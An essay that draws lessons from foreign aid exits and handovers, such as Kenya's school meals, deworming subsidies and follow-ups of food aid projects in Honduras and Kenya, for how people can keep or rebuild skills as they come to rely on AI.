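# Lessons from foreign aid exits for reducing human reliance on AI

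## What aid exits and AI reliance have in common, and where they differ

Foreign aid is the money, goods, staff and advice that governments, international bodies and charities send to poorer countries. Much of it comes as projects with a closing date. When a project closes, the organisation behind it leaves, and the school kitchens, clinics or water pumps it supported either continue under local management or stop. Aid agencies have managed these exits for decades and have written a lot of guidance on how to leave, but they have less often gone back to see what lasted.

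The growing use of AI raises a similar question. A doctor, recruiter or student often does better work with an AI system than without one, but this does not show what they could do if the system were gone. Designers who want AI to preserve or rebuild human skill need to know that. The aid record may help them because it is long and includes many failures. But it covers villages, charities and ministries, so applying its lessons to AI means arguing by analogy. Nobody appears to have published a detailed study of that analogy. Each lesson from aid is therefore a guess about AI until evidence on people who use AI supports it.

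### Exit, handover and sustainability

*Responsible exit from humanitarian interventions* (Tull, 2020) lists many terms for ending aid, including graduation, handing over, phasing down, phasing out, ramping down, transition and withdrawal, and notes that agencies sometimes use them interchangeably. Some agencies avoid "exit" because they fear the word will harm relations with local partners. *Program Graduation and Exit Strategies* (Rogers and Macías, 2004), a technical note for FANTA, a food and nutrition project funded by the US government, defines the terms more clearly. It defines exit as the withdrawal of all outside resources from the whole programme area, and graduation as the end of help in only some villages or for only some activities.

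An agency can simply stop if the change it brought about sustains itself. Farmers who earn more from a new seed keep planting it, and their neighbours may copy them. But many activities need fresh work or supplies every week, so the agency must find a successor to take them over. Handover is the transfer of a programme's tasks to a government, community group or other local body (aid documents also call this phase-over or transition). Staged withdrawal means reducing help step by step, with a period in which the successor runs things alone before the helper leaves for good. Rogers and Macías would give roughly the last two years of a typical five-year programme to staged withdrawal.

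Sustainability is the continuation of a programme's activities or benefits after outside help has ended. A benefit can outlast the activity that produced it, and local people may keep it going by other means. Checking whether activities or benefits have lasted requires a follow-up, which repeats the endline (the survey staff take when a project closes) some years later. Rogers and Macías noted in 2004 that evaluations after closure were rare, and Tull reported in 2020 that agencies still seldom budget for them, although Rogers and others did later return to food aid projects in four countries.

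Kenya's school meals programme illustrates these terms. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food agency, ran it jointly with the Ministry of Education. It began in 1980 with 240,000 children, according to WFP's *School Meals Programme in Kenya* (2018). In 2009 the government launched its own programme, which gives schools cash each term to buy food from local markets, and took responsibility for 540,000 of the children. By 2012 it had taken over all the semi-arid areas, and in 2015 it began taking over the drier counties, starting with Isiolo (WFP, *Government takes over school meals in Kenya from the World Food Programme*). In late 2017 the government was feeding 1.2 million children and WFP was still feeding 394,000. WFP's *School Meals in Kenya* (2017) places those 394,000 in four arid counties and the informal settlements of Nairobi, so most would have been hard to reach.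 The government took over the last of these schools in June 2018. It was then responsible for 1.6 million pupils in 4,048 schools, on a budget of 2.4 billion shillings, or almost US$24 million.

By one measure, Kenya's school feeding programme has lasted very well since the handover. The government reached 2.6 million children in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Feeding the Future*. But the Global Child Nutrition Foundation (GCNF, 2022) reported that funds fell short in 2020–2021 and that schools served meals on fewer days as enrolment rose. By August 2026 the programme had 3 billion shillings a year and needed between 7.8 and 12.7 billion, according to Education News' *School Feeding Programme faces Sh3 billion funding gap* (2026). Its budget has grown by a quarter since the handover, while the number of children has grown by more than 60 per cent. WFP still gives technical support, such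 as equipment for growing vegetables without soil. Kenya completed the handover after a nine-year staged withdrawal, but it is not yet an exit under Rogers and Macías's strict definition.

### Reliance, delegation and skill

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance on AI, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A person in a hurry may act on a system's advice without trusting it much. The paper focuses mainly on overreliance, in which people act on wrong output or hand over a decision they should have kept. One of its examples is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to spot it. The paper distinguishes overreliance from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which AI takes the place of a person's own judgement and learning. Either can occur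 without the other. Someone could depend heavily on an AI that is always right, and no mistakes would appear in their work to show that their own skill was fading.

Delegation, the share of tasks a person hands to AI, can rise quickly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three survey waves. Acceptance of AI for regular work rose from 19.0% in the first wave to 65.2% in the third, when consultation of AI on difficult problems was 74.0%. The paper treats this trend as a sign of skill loss, but its data don't show how well people perform without AI. The acceptance and consultation figures measure use, and the figures on ability are confidence ratings, such as 63.6% for solving complex problems independently.

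Measuring unaided performance, or how well a person or organisation does a task with the AI switched off, would settle the matter. A fall in unaided performance is the natural sign of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The best-known field evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it detected adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics dispute the result because the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' work did not fall significantly. Experiments that deliberately take AI away give cleaner comparisons.

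A person can also fail to acquire a skill at all. Medical educators call this never-skilling, and Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, explain why it needs to be treated separately from skill loss. A doctor who has lost a skill has an earlier record to compare with, and the obvious remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced, but a trainee who let AI write every diagnosis has no earlier record, so no test will show a decline. Tsim and colleagues found no direct evidence of never-skilling among doctors in training so far. Never-skilling is also not always harmful. They cite surgeons who trained after keyhole operations became standard, who never learned to work without the technique and do not need to.

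### The shared structure

Foreign aid and AI systems can both raise results for as long as they are present, but those results are a poor measure of the recipient's own ability, which may be growing or shrinking in the meantime. In a hypothetical district hospital, visiting foreign doctors treat 60 of every 100 patients and local doctors treat the other 40. Over five years, the visitors' share rises to 80. The hospital still treats as many patients and its annual figures look the same, but the local doctors now treat half as many patients as they did. They may have learned a lot from the visitors, or they may have spent the five years on paperwork.

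*Aid Dependence and Governance* (Bräutigam, 2000), a study for Sweden's foreign ministry, describes the harmful version. In countries that depended on aid, donors and foreign experts often took over critical functions of government and ran them through their own project offices. This is capacity substitution, which means doing a task for the recipient in the name of building the recipient's ability to do it. Donors hired away talented officials, and the ministries that lost them resemble the doctor who has lost a skill. Donors also brought in their own accountants, and many of these governments never developed the capacity for extensive audits, much like the trainee who never learned the skill. Programmes to improve the civil service tended to succeed for a while before the gains were lost.

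Aid can also leave a recipient stronger. Bräutigam writes that Taiwan and Botswana both had weak institutions when they began to receive aid, and both used it to build central government bodies that could manage the donors. Both later cut their dependence dramatically. In *Aid Dependence Reconsidered*, Azam, Devarajan and O'Connell (1999) built a model in which a country can settle into either high aid and weak institutions or low aid and strong ones. They cite Tanzania and South Korea to show how far experiences diverge. In their model, a country can end up with high aid and weak institutions even when donor and recipient both foresee the damage. If AI works in a similar way, which is conjecture, warnings about deskilling will not be enough, because a busy professional may foresee the loss and still find each act of delegation worthwhile. Tsim and colleagues describe this pattern in medicine,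 where delegating each task may be reasonable but doing so repeatedly erodes the skill.

AI users also show signs of moving in both directions. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports interviews with recruiters who use AI to assess job applicants. One had used ChatGPT to learn about the technologies in job descriptions, while some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI. The same person may even move in both directions on a single task. In a thought experiment in *SCAN* (2026), Tsim and Gutoreva describe a learner who picks up a skill with AI assistance, becomes good enough to delegate the task with confidence, and then delegates it so regularly that the skill erodes. According to the evidence so far, reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, people are often more capable with AI but may be less capable than before if they then lose access to it. The evidence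 for this loss of capability comes from a few small or disputed studies, and research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

Bräutigam defines aid dependence as a country's inability to perform core functions of government without foreign money and expertise. Because inability is hard to observe, she instead uses aid worth at least 10 per cent of national income, a level that more than 30 countries reached in 1997. She found worse governance where aid was heavier, even after allowing for economic decline, though she calls the analysis preliminary. But her threshold measures how much aid a country receives, not what it can do without it. Taiwan, for example, once received a great deal of aid while learning fast. Similarly, how much people delegate to AI is a weak measure of what they can do alone.

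### Four differences

Donors usually say that they will leave. Tull points out that humanitarian projects are meant to be temporary, and Bräutigam wanted donors and recipients to agree on an end to official aid within fifteen to twenty years. AI providers have no such plan. FT Chinese's comment piece *AI is the new foreign aid* describes OpenAI's work with a primary care provider in Kenya and Google's research centres in Kenya and Ghana, and concludes that the companies act from strategy, not altruism. One opinion article is weak evidence about motives, but the companies have a clear commercial reason not to plan an exit, since a customer who has learned to manage alone may stop paying. The difference is smaller in practice, because aid staff also want to keep their jobs and, as Rogers and Macías observed, many programmes roll over from one funding cycle to the next almost unchanged. Still,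 an aid project has a closing date, and someone must at least justify missing it, whereas with AI a school, an employer or the user would have to set one.

The kind of help also differs. Aid mostly supplies money, goods and staff, whereas AI does the work itself. When WFP handed over the Kenyan meals, the government's main task was to find the money. A junior doctor who has let AI write every discharge summary has a harder problem, because money cannot replace the reasoning that the doctor did not practise. Technical assistance, in which foreign experts do or direct the work, is the part of aid closest to AI, and it seems to be slow to replace. According to Tull, Botswana's government was already running most activities when donors left, but it argued then and later that it should have had more time to phase out technical assistance. On this point, the record on foreign experts is probably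 a better guide to AI than the record on food or cash.

AI can often be switched back on within minutes, but aid cannot. Denmark gave Malawi six months' notice of its exit, and Malawi's agriculture budget came up 40 per cent short, with lasting harm to research. A recruiter who struggles through a morning without AI can just reopen the program. This makes it easy to test unaided performance, which a ministry could hardly do by suspending aid for a week. Easy access may also weaken the reason to stay in practice. Bräutigam describes governments that took bigger risks with their budgets because they expected donors to rescue them, and a user who expects AI to be there tomorrow is in a comparable position. However, a provider can suffer an outage or withdraw a product. A fallback is the people or procedures that take over when AI fails or is unavailable. A backstop is reserve help that a recipient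 can call on if a handover fails, such as an aid agency that has left one village but keeps staff in the next.

Finally, AI keeps improving, whereas school lunches changed little between 2009 and 2018, so Kenya's government could hope to match what WFP had provided. Suppose a translator gets 80 of 100 sentences right alone and 90 with AI, and next year's model raises the aided score to 97. The gap grows from 10 to 17 even though the translator's own skill hasn't declined. An aid evaluator can reasonably ask whether results after exit are as good as they were at the endline, but a person who has worked with AI may never match their aided results alone, however skilled they are. It makes more sense to compare the translator's unaided score with their own earlier unaided score, or with the lowest score that would be safe on a day without AI.

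## Deciding which help should end

Before planning a handover, a donor has to decide whether the help should end. Donors have usually decided this by estimating when a country's economy could grow without aid, or by setting an income level above which a country no longer qualifies. Both methods rely on national accounts, which show little about what people in the country can do for themselves.

### When a country can grow without aid

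Early aid planners expected aid to end. *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries*, an early plan with tables of capital flows up to 1976, defined the purpose of aid as speeding up development until a country could sustain satisfactory growth by itself. In 1966 Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout, economists at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), turned this aim into a calculation.

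In *Foreign Assistance and Economic Development Revisited*, Fei and Ranis (1967) work out step by step when aid can end. A typical poor country starts with too few managers, skilled workers and civil servants to plan and run investment projects, so investment can grow only as fast as people learn these skills. As they learn, they start more projects than the country's savings can fund, and the need for aid rises. Once the economy reaches its target rate of growth, the main shortage is savings, and later it is foreign currency to pay for imports. Aid always covers the larger of two gaps, one between investment and savings and the other between imports and exports, and it can end when the country has closed both.

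An exit date for aid can be calculated from the savings gap. Suppose a country with an income of 100 wants to grow by 5 per cent a year and needs 3 units of capital for each extra unit of output. It must invest 15 per cent of its income each year. It saves 10, so it needs 5 in aid. If people save 20 per cent of every addition to their income, the gap shrinks as the country grows and closes when income reaches 200, after about fourteen years. If they save only 12 per cent of each addition, the gap is 8 after the same fourteen years and keeps widening, so aid never ends.

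Fei and Ranis doubted that these rates would stay constant while a whole economy changed. They also wanted a better argument that skill grows at a steady pace through practice. And they thought Chenery and Strout had left out the most likely case, in which donors give less than the gap and the country has to cut back.

The early results of aid were mixed. According to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Chenery and Strout named Greece, Israel, Taiwan and the Philippines as striking examples of what aid could do. The State Department's *Report of the President’s Task Force on Foreign Economic Policy*, from the 1960s, credits growth and increasing political stability in Taiwan, Greece, Iran and Israel with allowing the United States to phase out economic aid. It counts South Korea and Turkey, which received similarly large sums, as disappointments. South Korea later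 became a standard example of a country that outgrew aid, so its slow start was a poor guide to its potential.

Easterly (1999), in *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, tested the version of the calculation that aid agencies were still using three decades later. More than 90 per cent of the World Bank's country economists used some form of it to project growth and aid needs. If it were right, each extra dollar of aid would add at least a dollar of investment, and investment would soon raise growth in a fixed proportion. Easterly found the expected link between aid and investment in 6 of 88 countries, and two of those six, Hong Kong and China, received hardly any aid. He found the expected link between investment and growth in 4 of 138 countries. Only Tunisia passed both tests, and one success could easily be chance. The model predicted that Zambia would become an industrialised country, but in the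 1990s it was still one of the poorest in the world.

These results don't show that aid failed. As Easterly points out, a drought can cut investment and bring in aid at the same time, and the tests cover only the short run. But the formula did so badly over a few years that there is little reason to trust an exit date it sets fourteen years away. Easterly also argued that aid in proportion to a government's savings gap rewards it for saving too little. The formula is limited as a comparison for AI because after the first phase it measures only money, and a country could close both gaps while foreign experts still ran its ministries.

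### Income thresholds

An income threshold is much easier to apply. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, uses one to decide when a country should start taking over the cost of its vaccines. The Center for Global Development wants donors to concentrate on low-income countries, those with a national income below $1,135 per person. In 2021, aid and other official finance equalled 62 per cent of fixed investment in those countries. In middle-income countries, aid was less than 0.25 per cent of national income.

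This is a good argument about where a dollar of aid does most, but a weaker guide to which countries can manage without it. Thirteen middle-income economies still receive aid worth more than a tenth of their national income: Ukraine, the West Bank and Gaza, and eleven small island states. Average income also doesn't measure what people have learned to do. A country that finds oil can cross the income threshold in a year without training any nurses. An employer who took AI away from staff because their results with it had passed some target would be making the same mistake, since those results don't show what staff can do without it.

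### Help that may never need to end

Kremer and Miguel (2007) argue in *The Illusion of Sustainability* that some help should not end, a possibility that neither method allows for. They studied a deworming programme in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya where more than 90 per cent of schoolchildren had intestinal worms. The drugs are cheap, but children soon catch worms again and need treatment twice a year indefinitely. ICS Africa, a Dutch charity, ran the programme with Kenya's health ministry in 75 schools, which joined in three randomly assigned groups of 25 between 1998 and 2001.

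The charity liked communities to share the cost of its projects, so in 2001 it began to charge families at 25 schools, chosen at random from the 50 that had joined first. The fee averaged just over US$0.30 a child, about a fifth of the real cost. The share of households that took the drugs was 75 per cent where treatment stayed free and 19 per cent where there was a fee. Because the fee was per family, parents with several children paid less for each child, but take-up fell just as much among them. Sicker pupils were no more likely to pay, so the fee did not direct the drugs to those who needed them most. It also saved very little, reducing the public cost of treating each pupil only from about $1.48 to $1.37.

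Teaching and persuasion did no better. Lessons on avoiding worms cost at least $0.44 per pupil per year, nearly as much as a Tanzanian programme spent on buying and delivering the drugs. A year later, pupils who had received the lessons were no cleaner, no more likely to wear shoes and no less likely to go into lakes and streams. Staff also asked a random group of pupils in advance whether they would take the drugs, and 98 per cent said yes, but asking them did not raise take-up. Parents who knew more families at the early schools were less likely to have their own children treated, apparently because they had heard that the drugs did little for the child who took them.

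Kremer and Miguel think these parents had a point. They had earlier estimated that three quarters of the benefit of deworming goes to other people, who are less likely to catch worms from a treated child. A family that pays for the drug is mostly buying a benefit for its neighbours, and training will not change that. They conclude that deworming, and probably the control of other infectious diseases, needs a continuing subsidy from taxpayers or donors. They think agencies favour "sustainable" projects because bold claims attract funds from people who can't easily check them.

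The study covers only one district. The fee also came after two or three years of free treatment, so families may have refused to pay because they had come to expect treatment for free. Kremer and Miguel could not test this directly, though the fee had a similar effect in schools with two free years and in schools with three. Their argument applies only where the person who has to act gets little of the benefit, so it does not extend to a farmer who plants better seed and gets most of the benefit.

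A permanent subsidy also needs someone to fund it permanently. Kremer and Miguel admit that donors have rarely funded local services for long and that African governments have a poor record of providing them. The Center for Global Development, writing after the recent cuts, calls USAID "a husk" and thinks total aid could fall by 20 per cent, or about $40 billion, within two years. Aid fell by a similar amount in the early 1990s, after the Cold War, and took about a decade to recover, which is a long time for a child who needs tablets every six months. For roads and wells, Kremer and Miguel suggest that donors endow a maintenance fund, which would at least protect the money from later budget cuts.

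A health ministry should know what it would do if the donor funding its deworming program left, though the risk of withdrawal does not make exit the right goal. The same probably applies to AI. A hospital may have good reason to use AI indefinitely and still need some staff who can work without it. It then mainly has to decide which skills to keep in reserve, rather than when to stop using AI.

### Skill as a reserve against AI failure

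*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this decision for an employer whose AI does a task better than the staff. In the model, AI can improve in capability, which is how good its output is when it works, or in reliability, which is how often it works. The employer chooses the level of engagement, meaning how much of the work passes through a person. Engagement lowers output today because the worker is less good at the task than the AI. But it also builds the worker's skill, or at least slows its loss, and the employer will need that skill whenever the AI fails.

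Their model has two periods, now and later. If wages are set aside, it pays to engage a worker now when

β × π₂ × (φπ₁ + γ) > δ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the chances that the AI fails now and later, γ is the rate at which unused skill fades, φ is the rate at which workers learn, and β discounts the future. On the other side, δ is how far involving the worker lowers output from the AI's level towards the worker's own. The AI's capability does not appear in this condition because a more capable AI improves output only when it works, and when it fails the employer still has only the worker.

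Greater reliability affects the condition by lowering both π₂ and π₁. The employer will need the worker's skill less often as π₂ falls, but the fall in π₁ also leaves the worker fewer failures to practise on, so each hour of engagement builds less skill. Two of the paper's charts use a learning rate of 0.5 and a fading rate of 0.3. With those values, keeping a worker's skill level steady requires 75 per cent engagement if the AI fails a fifth of the time, and 97 per cent if it fails only 2 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent engagement, the employer would give up about 5 per cent of the AI's advantage over the worker if δ is 0.05, as in one chart, and nearly half of it if δ is 0.5, as in the other.

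The engagement figures depend on the assumption that people learn best from a system that usually works and sometimes fails. An employer can also switch the AI off on purpose, so that practice doesn't depend on breakdowns. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that set aside AI-free settings or require staff to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI.

### A worked example

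In an invented example, a clinic handles 10,000 cases a year, and AI is unavailable for 200 of them. Staff who have kept in practice get 180 of those 200 right, while staff who have not get 120 right. To stay in practice, the staff handle 500 cases a year without AI and get 25 fewer of them right than the AI would have.

| | AI unavailable for 2% of cases | AI unavailable for 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
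| Cases without AI | 200 | 50 |
| Correct with practised staff | 180 | 45 |
| Correct with unpractised staff | 120 | 30 |
| Correct cases gained through practice | 60 | 15 |
| Correct cases lost during practice | 25 | 25 |
| Net effect of practice | +35 | −10 |

If AI is unavailable for less than about 0.8 per cent of cases, the clinic does more harm by practising the skill than by letting it go. Practising does less harm if AI is unavailable more often than that.

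Small changes to the example can change whether practice is worthwhile. If three quarters of the 200 cases can wait until the AI is running again, only 50 need a person, and practice is no longer worthwhile even when the AI is unavailable for 2 per cent of cases. But if those 50 are emergencies in which errors do twice the usual harm, practice is worthwhile again, because its benefit equals 30 ordinary cases, more than the 25 lost. The clinic might also lose the AI for much longer than an ordinary outage, as Busia's schools might lose their donor. A one in a hundred chance each year of losing it for the whole year adds as many as 30 cases to the value of practice, twice what brief outages contribute when the AI is unavailable for 0.5 per cent of cases. The true figure would be lower, because staff would relearn during the year or the clinic would find another supplier.

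The most important omission is AI's own mistakes. In the model of Singh and colleagues, a worker less skilled than the AI can only make its output worse while the AI is working, so checking is pointless. In reality, people and AI systems make different mistakes. The clinic's AI is right 95 per cent of the time, which leaves roughly 470 wrong answers a year among the cases it handles at the higher level of reliability. If practice helped staff catch an extra one in twenty of these, they would correct about 24 more cases a year, which would be enough to make practice worthwhile after all.

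It is uncertain whether a clinic's staff would catch an AI's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people's work should move towards checking and oversight, but it also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together often did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Most of those experiments predate today's language models. A reviewer can also overrule a correct answer, and someone who is good at doing a task may not be good at checking it. A clinic would have to count both the errors its staff catch and the ones they introduce.

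The example also assumes that staff are in practice at the start. If they have already slipped to 60 per cent, the loss on each of their first practice cases will be 35 points instead of 5. Keeping a skill may therefore be worthwhile even where rebuilding it would not be, so an employer should decide whether to keep it before it is lost.

### The case for letting skills go

The 25 cases lost to practice are people who would have received a better answer from the AI. A clinic that keeps its staff in practice is asking those patients to accept a worse answer for the benefit of others, which gets harder to justify as AI becomes more reliable. In the model of Singh and colleagues, an employer who cares only about having staff as a fallback also cuts back on practice as reliability rises. Even before reliability rises, the employer aims only for staff who are good enough to take over, because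 more skill would cost more than it returned.

People have also come to rely on tools for many skills with little apparent harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem solving. Hardly anyone now thinks that literacy made people less capable, though Plato worried about what writing would do to memory. A review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology more. Some skills do seem to fade. People who habitually use satellite navigation have worse spatial memory, and it declines faster over three years, but many drivers would accept that to get lost less often.

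This evidence has weaknesses. The study of older adults is correlational, and people whose memory is failing may give up on new devices. The calculator studies took place in classrooms, where pupils also had a teacher. Generative AI may also be different, because it can compose a whole argument or diagnosis, while a calculator does only the sums. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats that difference as a hypothesis with limited support so far. The disputed colonoscopy study is some evidence that skill can fade, but it can't show whether the skill was worth keeping.

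Given this history, it seems reasonable to let a skill go unless someone can say when losing it would do harm. A skill is worth keeping if practice is expected to prevent harm that outweighs the harm and expense of practising. The harm prevented can be estimated by multiplying the number of urgent cases that staff will have to handle without AI by the accuracy they would lose without practice and by the seriousness of an error. The estimate should also include the harm from AI mistakes that only practised staff would catch. A skill can also be worth keeping because people need it to learn another skill that passes this test.

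Pharmacists probably need to stay able to recognise a tenfold overdose without AI, because the error can kill and there may be no time to wait for a system to restart. People don't need to stay able to format a bibliography by hand, because the work can wait and anyone can relearn it in an afternoon. Most skills fall somewhere between these two, and for those the employer needs figures on how well staff perform without AI. Not everyone has to keep every skill. If only a few urgent cases arise during an outage, a small group of practised staff may be enough, provided they are on duty when it happens.

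Even when the rule favours practice, an employer may decline to pay for it. Workers take their skills with them when they change jobs, so part of the benefit goes to the next employer. Singh and colleagues give an example of two identical firms, only one of which builds its workers' skill. Workers later move between them, and the firm that did not build skill earns more, 7.73 per worker against 7.47. If workers care a great deal about what a job teaches them, firms can instead gain by offering practice to attract them, especially to those whose skill is already close to the AI's. Where workers care less, employers are much like the parents in Busia, who were asked to pay for something that mostly helped other people. By analogy, a professional body or a regulator might have to keep requiring the practice or paying for it.

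## What lasted after aid projects closed

Aid staff carry out an endline survey while their food, money and vehicles are still in the village, so it can't show what will happen after they leave. Rogers and Coates (2015) wrote one of the most thorough follow-ups, *Sustaining Development*, which tracked 12 American food aid projects in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya for two to three years after they closed.

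### Going back to twelve projects

Food for Peace, the food aid office of USAID, paid for the projects, and charities ran them. Most projects combined several kinds of help. For example, one might give food rations to mothers who brought young children for growth monitoring (regular weighing to spot poor growth), pipe water to houses and teach farmers to grow crops for sale. Food for Peace had required plans for lasting benefits since 2006. But the researchers read the applications of 55 projects running in 2009 and found that most described those plans only briefly and in general terms.

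The team interviewed staff, volunteers, farmers and mothers around the time each project closed, and again one and two years later. In Honduras a political crisis reduced the first round to phone calls, and India had only two rounds. The team also repeated each project's endline survey, two years after closure in Bolivia, Honduras and India and three years after in Kenya. They kept the original questions, even where they could have improved them. In all but one project they surveyed in the same season as the original, which matters because families often have less to eat before a harvest than after it.

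The interviews sometimes picked up changes that the surveys missed. In the part of northern Kenya where the charity Food for the Hungry worked, the share of mothers taking their children to growth monitoring fell sharply in the year after the rations stopped, and recovered when a drought brought emergency rations back. The surveys showed only a small drop, from 96 per cent at closure to 91 per cent three years later.

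None of the projects had a control group, such as similar villages that received no help. The share of underweight children in the same part of Kenya rose from 24 to 42 per cent, but the follow-up took place during the severe food emergency of 2011, and without a comparison nobody can say how much of the rise would have happened anyway. The researchers also couldn't return to the same households, because the endline surveys had not recorded which ones took part. They counted a result as sustained if it showed no statistically significant change, and this included some large falls, such as a drop in average bean yields from 766 to 185 kilograms per hectare in one Kenyan project.

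### Results at closure were a poor guide

Rogers and Coates found that good results at closure did not reliably predict lasting ones, and that large gains were no more likely to last than small ones. The table uses their figures to show how many projects had improved, stayed about the same or worsened on each measure by the follow-up. Not every project had figures for every measure.

| | Improved | No significant change | Worsened |
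|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive breastfeeding | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Child stunting | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Access to an improved water source | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Attendance at growth monitoring | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Handwashing | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Use of the farming methods taught | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Feeding children during illness | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Even on a single measure, results at closure were a poor guide to later results. In Honduras, 90 per cent of households met the handwashing standard in the area served by ADRA, the Adventist Development and Relief Agency, and 87 per cent did so in the area served by Save the Children. Two years later, the figures were 17 per cent for ADRA and 79 per cent for Save the Children. The surveys may exaggerate ADRA's drop, because the charities ran their own endline surveys and people may overstate good habits to an organisation that is still helping them. But the same problem would apply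 to Save the Children, whose figure fell by only 8 points.

A benefit can last even after the activities behind it have declined. Stunting (being too short for one's age, a sign of long-term poor nutrition) got significantly worse in only one of 11 projects, although many of the habits meant to prevent it had faded. In Honduras, the follow-up measured children aged 6 to 24 months, most of whom were born after the projects had closed and so never received the rations themselves. Piped water may have protected them, or children's health may have been improving across the country for other reasons. A control group would have helped to settle this.

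### Two farm projects in Honduras

ADRA and World Vision, another Christian charity, both taught Honduran farmers better methods and encouraged them to sell more of what they grew. *Sustaining Development* (Rogers, Sanchez and Fierstein, 2016), the study's separate volume on Honduras, describes what happened to each project. When the projects closed in 2009, ADRA's looked more successful.

| | ADRA, 2009 | ADRA, 2011 | World Vision, 2009 | World Vision, 2011 |
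|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers selling any crops | 87% | 49% | 54% | 55% |
| Farmers growing a promoted new crop | 61% | 3% | 8% | 7% |
| Farmers using at least a fifth of the methods taught | 96% | 9% | 83% | 47% |
| Average yearly income from crops, without extreme values | $720 | $358 | $521 | $889 |
| Food groups eaten per day | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

ADRA had done much of the selling itself. Until the project closed, it gave farmers free transport to market, cheap supplies and information about prices. It then handed this work over in about four months, mostly to village loan funds it had set up only to provide credit. Two years later, none of the ADRA communities in the survey had a working loan fund. ADRA had also helped a group of chilli growers get a contract with a large exporter. They kept it for a year, then lost it because they could not grow enough chillies and struggled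 to get them to a commercial centre. In the survey, 114 of 771 farmers grew broccoli in 2009, but only one of 557 did in 2011.

World Vision took 12 to 18 months to leave, and it left the most promising communities last. It put coffee growers in touch with exporters, who wanted a steady supply of good coffee and so gave the growers credit and advice. After World Vision left, the share of farmers selling coffee stayed about the same, and the share selling other crops rose from 17 to 24 per cent.

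World Vision also had easier conditions than ADRA. Its farmers already grew coffee, and coffee prices were unusually high in 2010 and 2011. ADRA had chosen to work in some of the poorest parts of the country, and floods hit its area in 2011. By the 2012–13 season, coffee prices had fallen to about 60 per cent of their level at closure, so a later survey of World Vision's farmers might have found much lower incomes. Those farmers' average income had risen but their median income had not, which suggests that the biggest sellers gained most.

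The two ADRA surveys may also have reached different kinds of farmers. Nine in ten farmers in the first survey had received training, compared with one in ten in the second. But this can't explain most of the drop, because among trained farmers alone, the share using at least a fifth of the methods fell from 99 to 21 per cent.

Save the Children's farm project in Honduras helps separate the effect of a slow exit from the advantages of growing coffee. The project operated in areas prone to drought and flooding, where only a fifth of farmers sold any crops at the follow-up. But Save the Children left about as gradually as World Vision did, and 57 per cent of its farmers were still using at least a fifth of the methods, down from 79 per cent at closure. A slow exit therefore plausibly helped farmers keep using the methods, although three projects are too few to prove it.

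ADRA's project may also have mattered less to families than its collapse suggests. After the project closed, the share of households in its area that reported having enough food all year rose from 64 to 81 per cent. Families may have had other income, such as money from relatives who had migrated.

### The four conditions

After the first round of interviews, Rogers and Coates proposed four conditions for an activity to last. It needs resources, meaning a source of money and supplies to replace what the project gave. It needs capacity, meaning technical and managerial skill and a way to keep that skill up to date. It needs motivation, both for the people who provide a service and for those who use it. It often needs links to a lasting institution, such as a ministry or a commercial buyer, that can supply whatever is missing. They concluded that the first three were always necessary and that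 links were usually important.

In Honduras, elected village committees ran piped water systems. They charged households a monthly fee, cut off those who didn't pay, and accounted for the money at open monthly meetings. Most of the committees interviewed employed plumbers. People paid because they wanted water at home, and the fees covered repairs. Two years after the aid projects closed, about nine in ten communities still had a working committee. The committees had been running their systems for some time before the charities left, as had Kenyan savings groups that lasted equally well.

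The charities had wanted the committees to come under municipal governments, but most refused because they feared that officials would spend the fees on other things. In the village of Azacualpa, the municipality gained control of the fees and diverted some of them. Rates went up, the supply became unreliable and 60 per cent of users defaulted. A committee can be worse off linked to an institution with other priorities than it would be on its own.

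Wider evidence on rural water supports village management. Dale Whittington and colleagues studied 400 communities in Bolivia, Peru and Ghana and reported in 2009 that, to their surprise, the great majority of village water systems were performing well. But village management doesn't guarantee success. In parts of Kenya, committees in the food aid projects looked after boreholes some distance from people's homes. When the supply became unreliable, users stopped paying, and the committees could not make them pay. In the area served by the charity CARE, the share of households with an improved water source fell from 77 to 54 per cent.

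Even the successful Honduran committees mostly failed to keep up water testing. The charities had arranged the tests until they left, and then advised the committees to take over. Rogers and colleagues blame the failure partly on lack of experience, since no committee had ever had to find a laboratory or pay for a test. But many committees also stopped chlorinating water, which they had learned to do, because people disliked the taste. In the town of Belén Gualcho, residents accepted chlorine after a hepatitis outbreak, when the municipality required it. It is therefore hard to say whether practice alone would have kept the testing going.

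Some of the benefit lasted in another form. In Save the Children's area, the share of households whose water was chlorinated at the village tank fell from 15 to 9 per cent, but the share using chlorine at home rose from 29 to 55 per cent. Evaluators who checked only the tanks would have missed the increase in home use.

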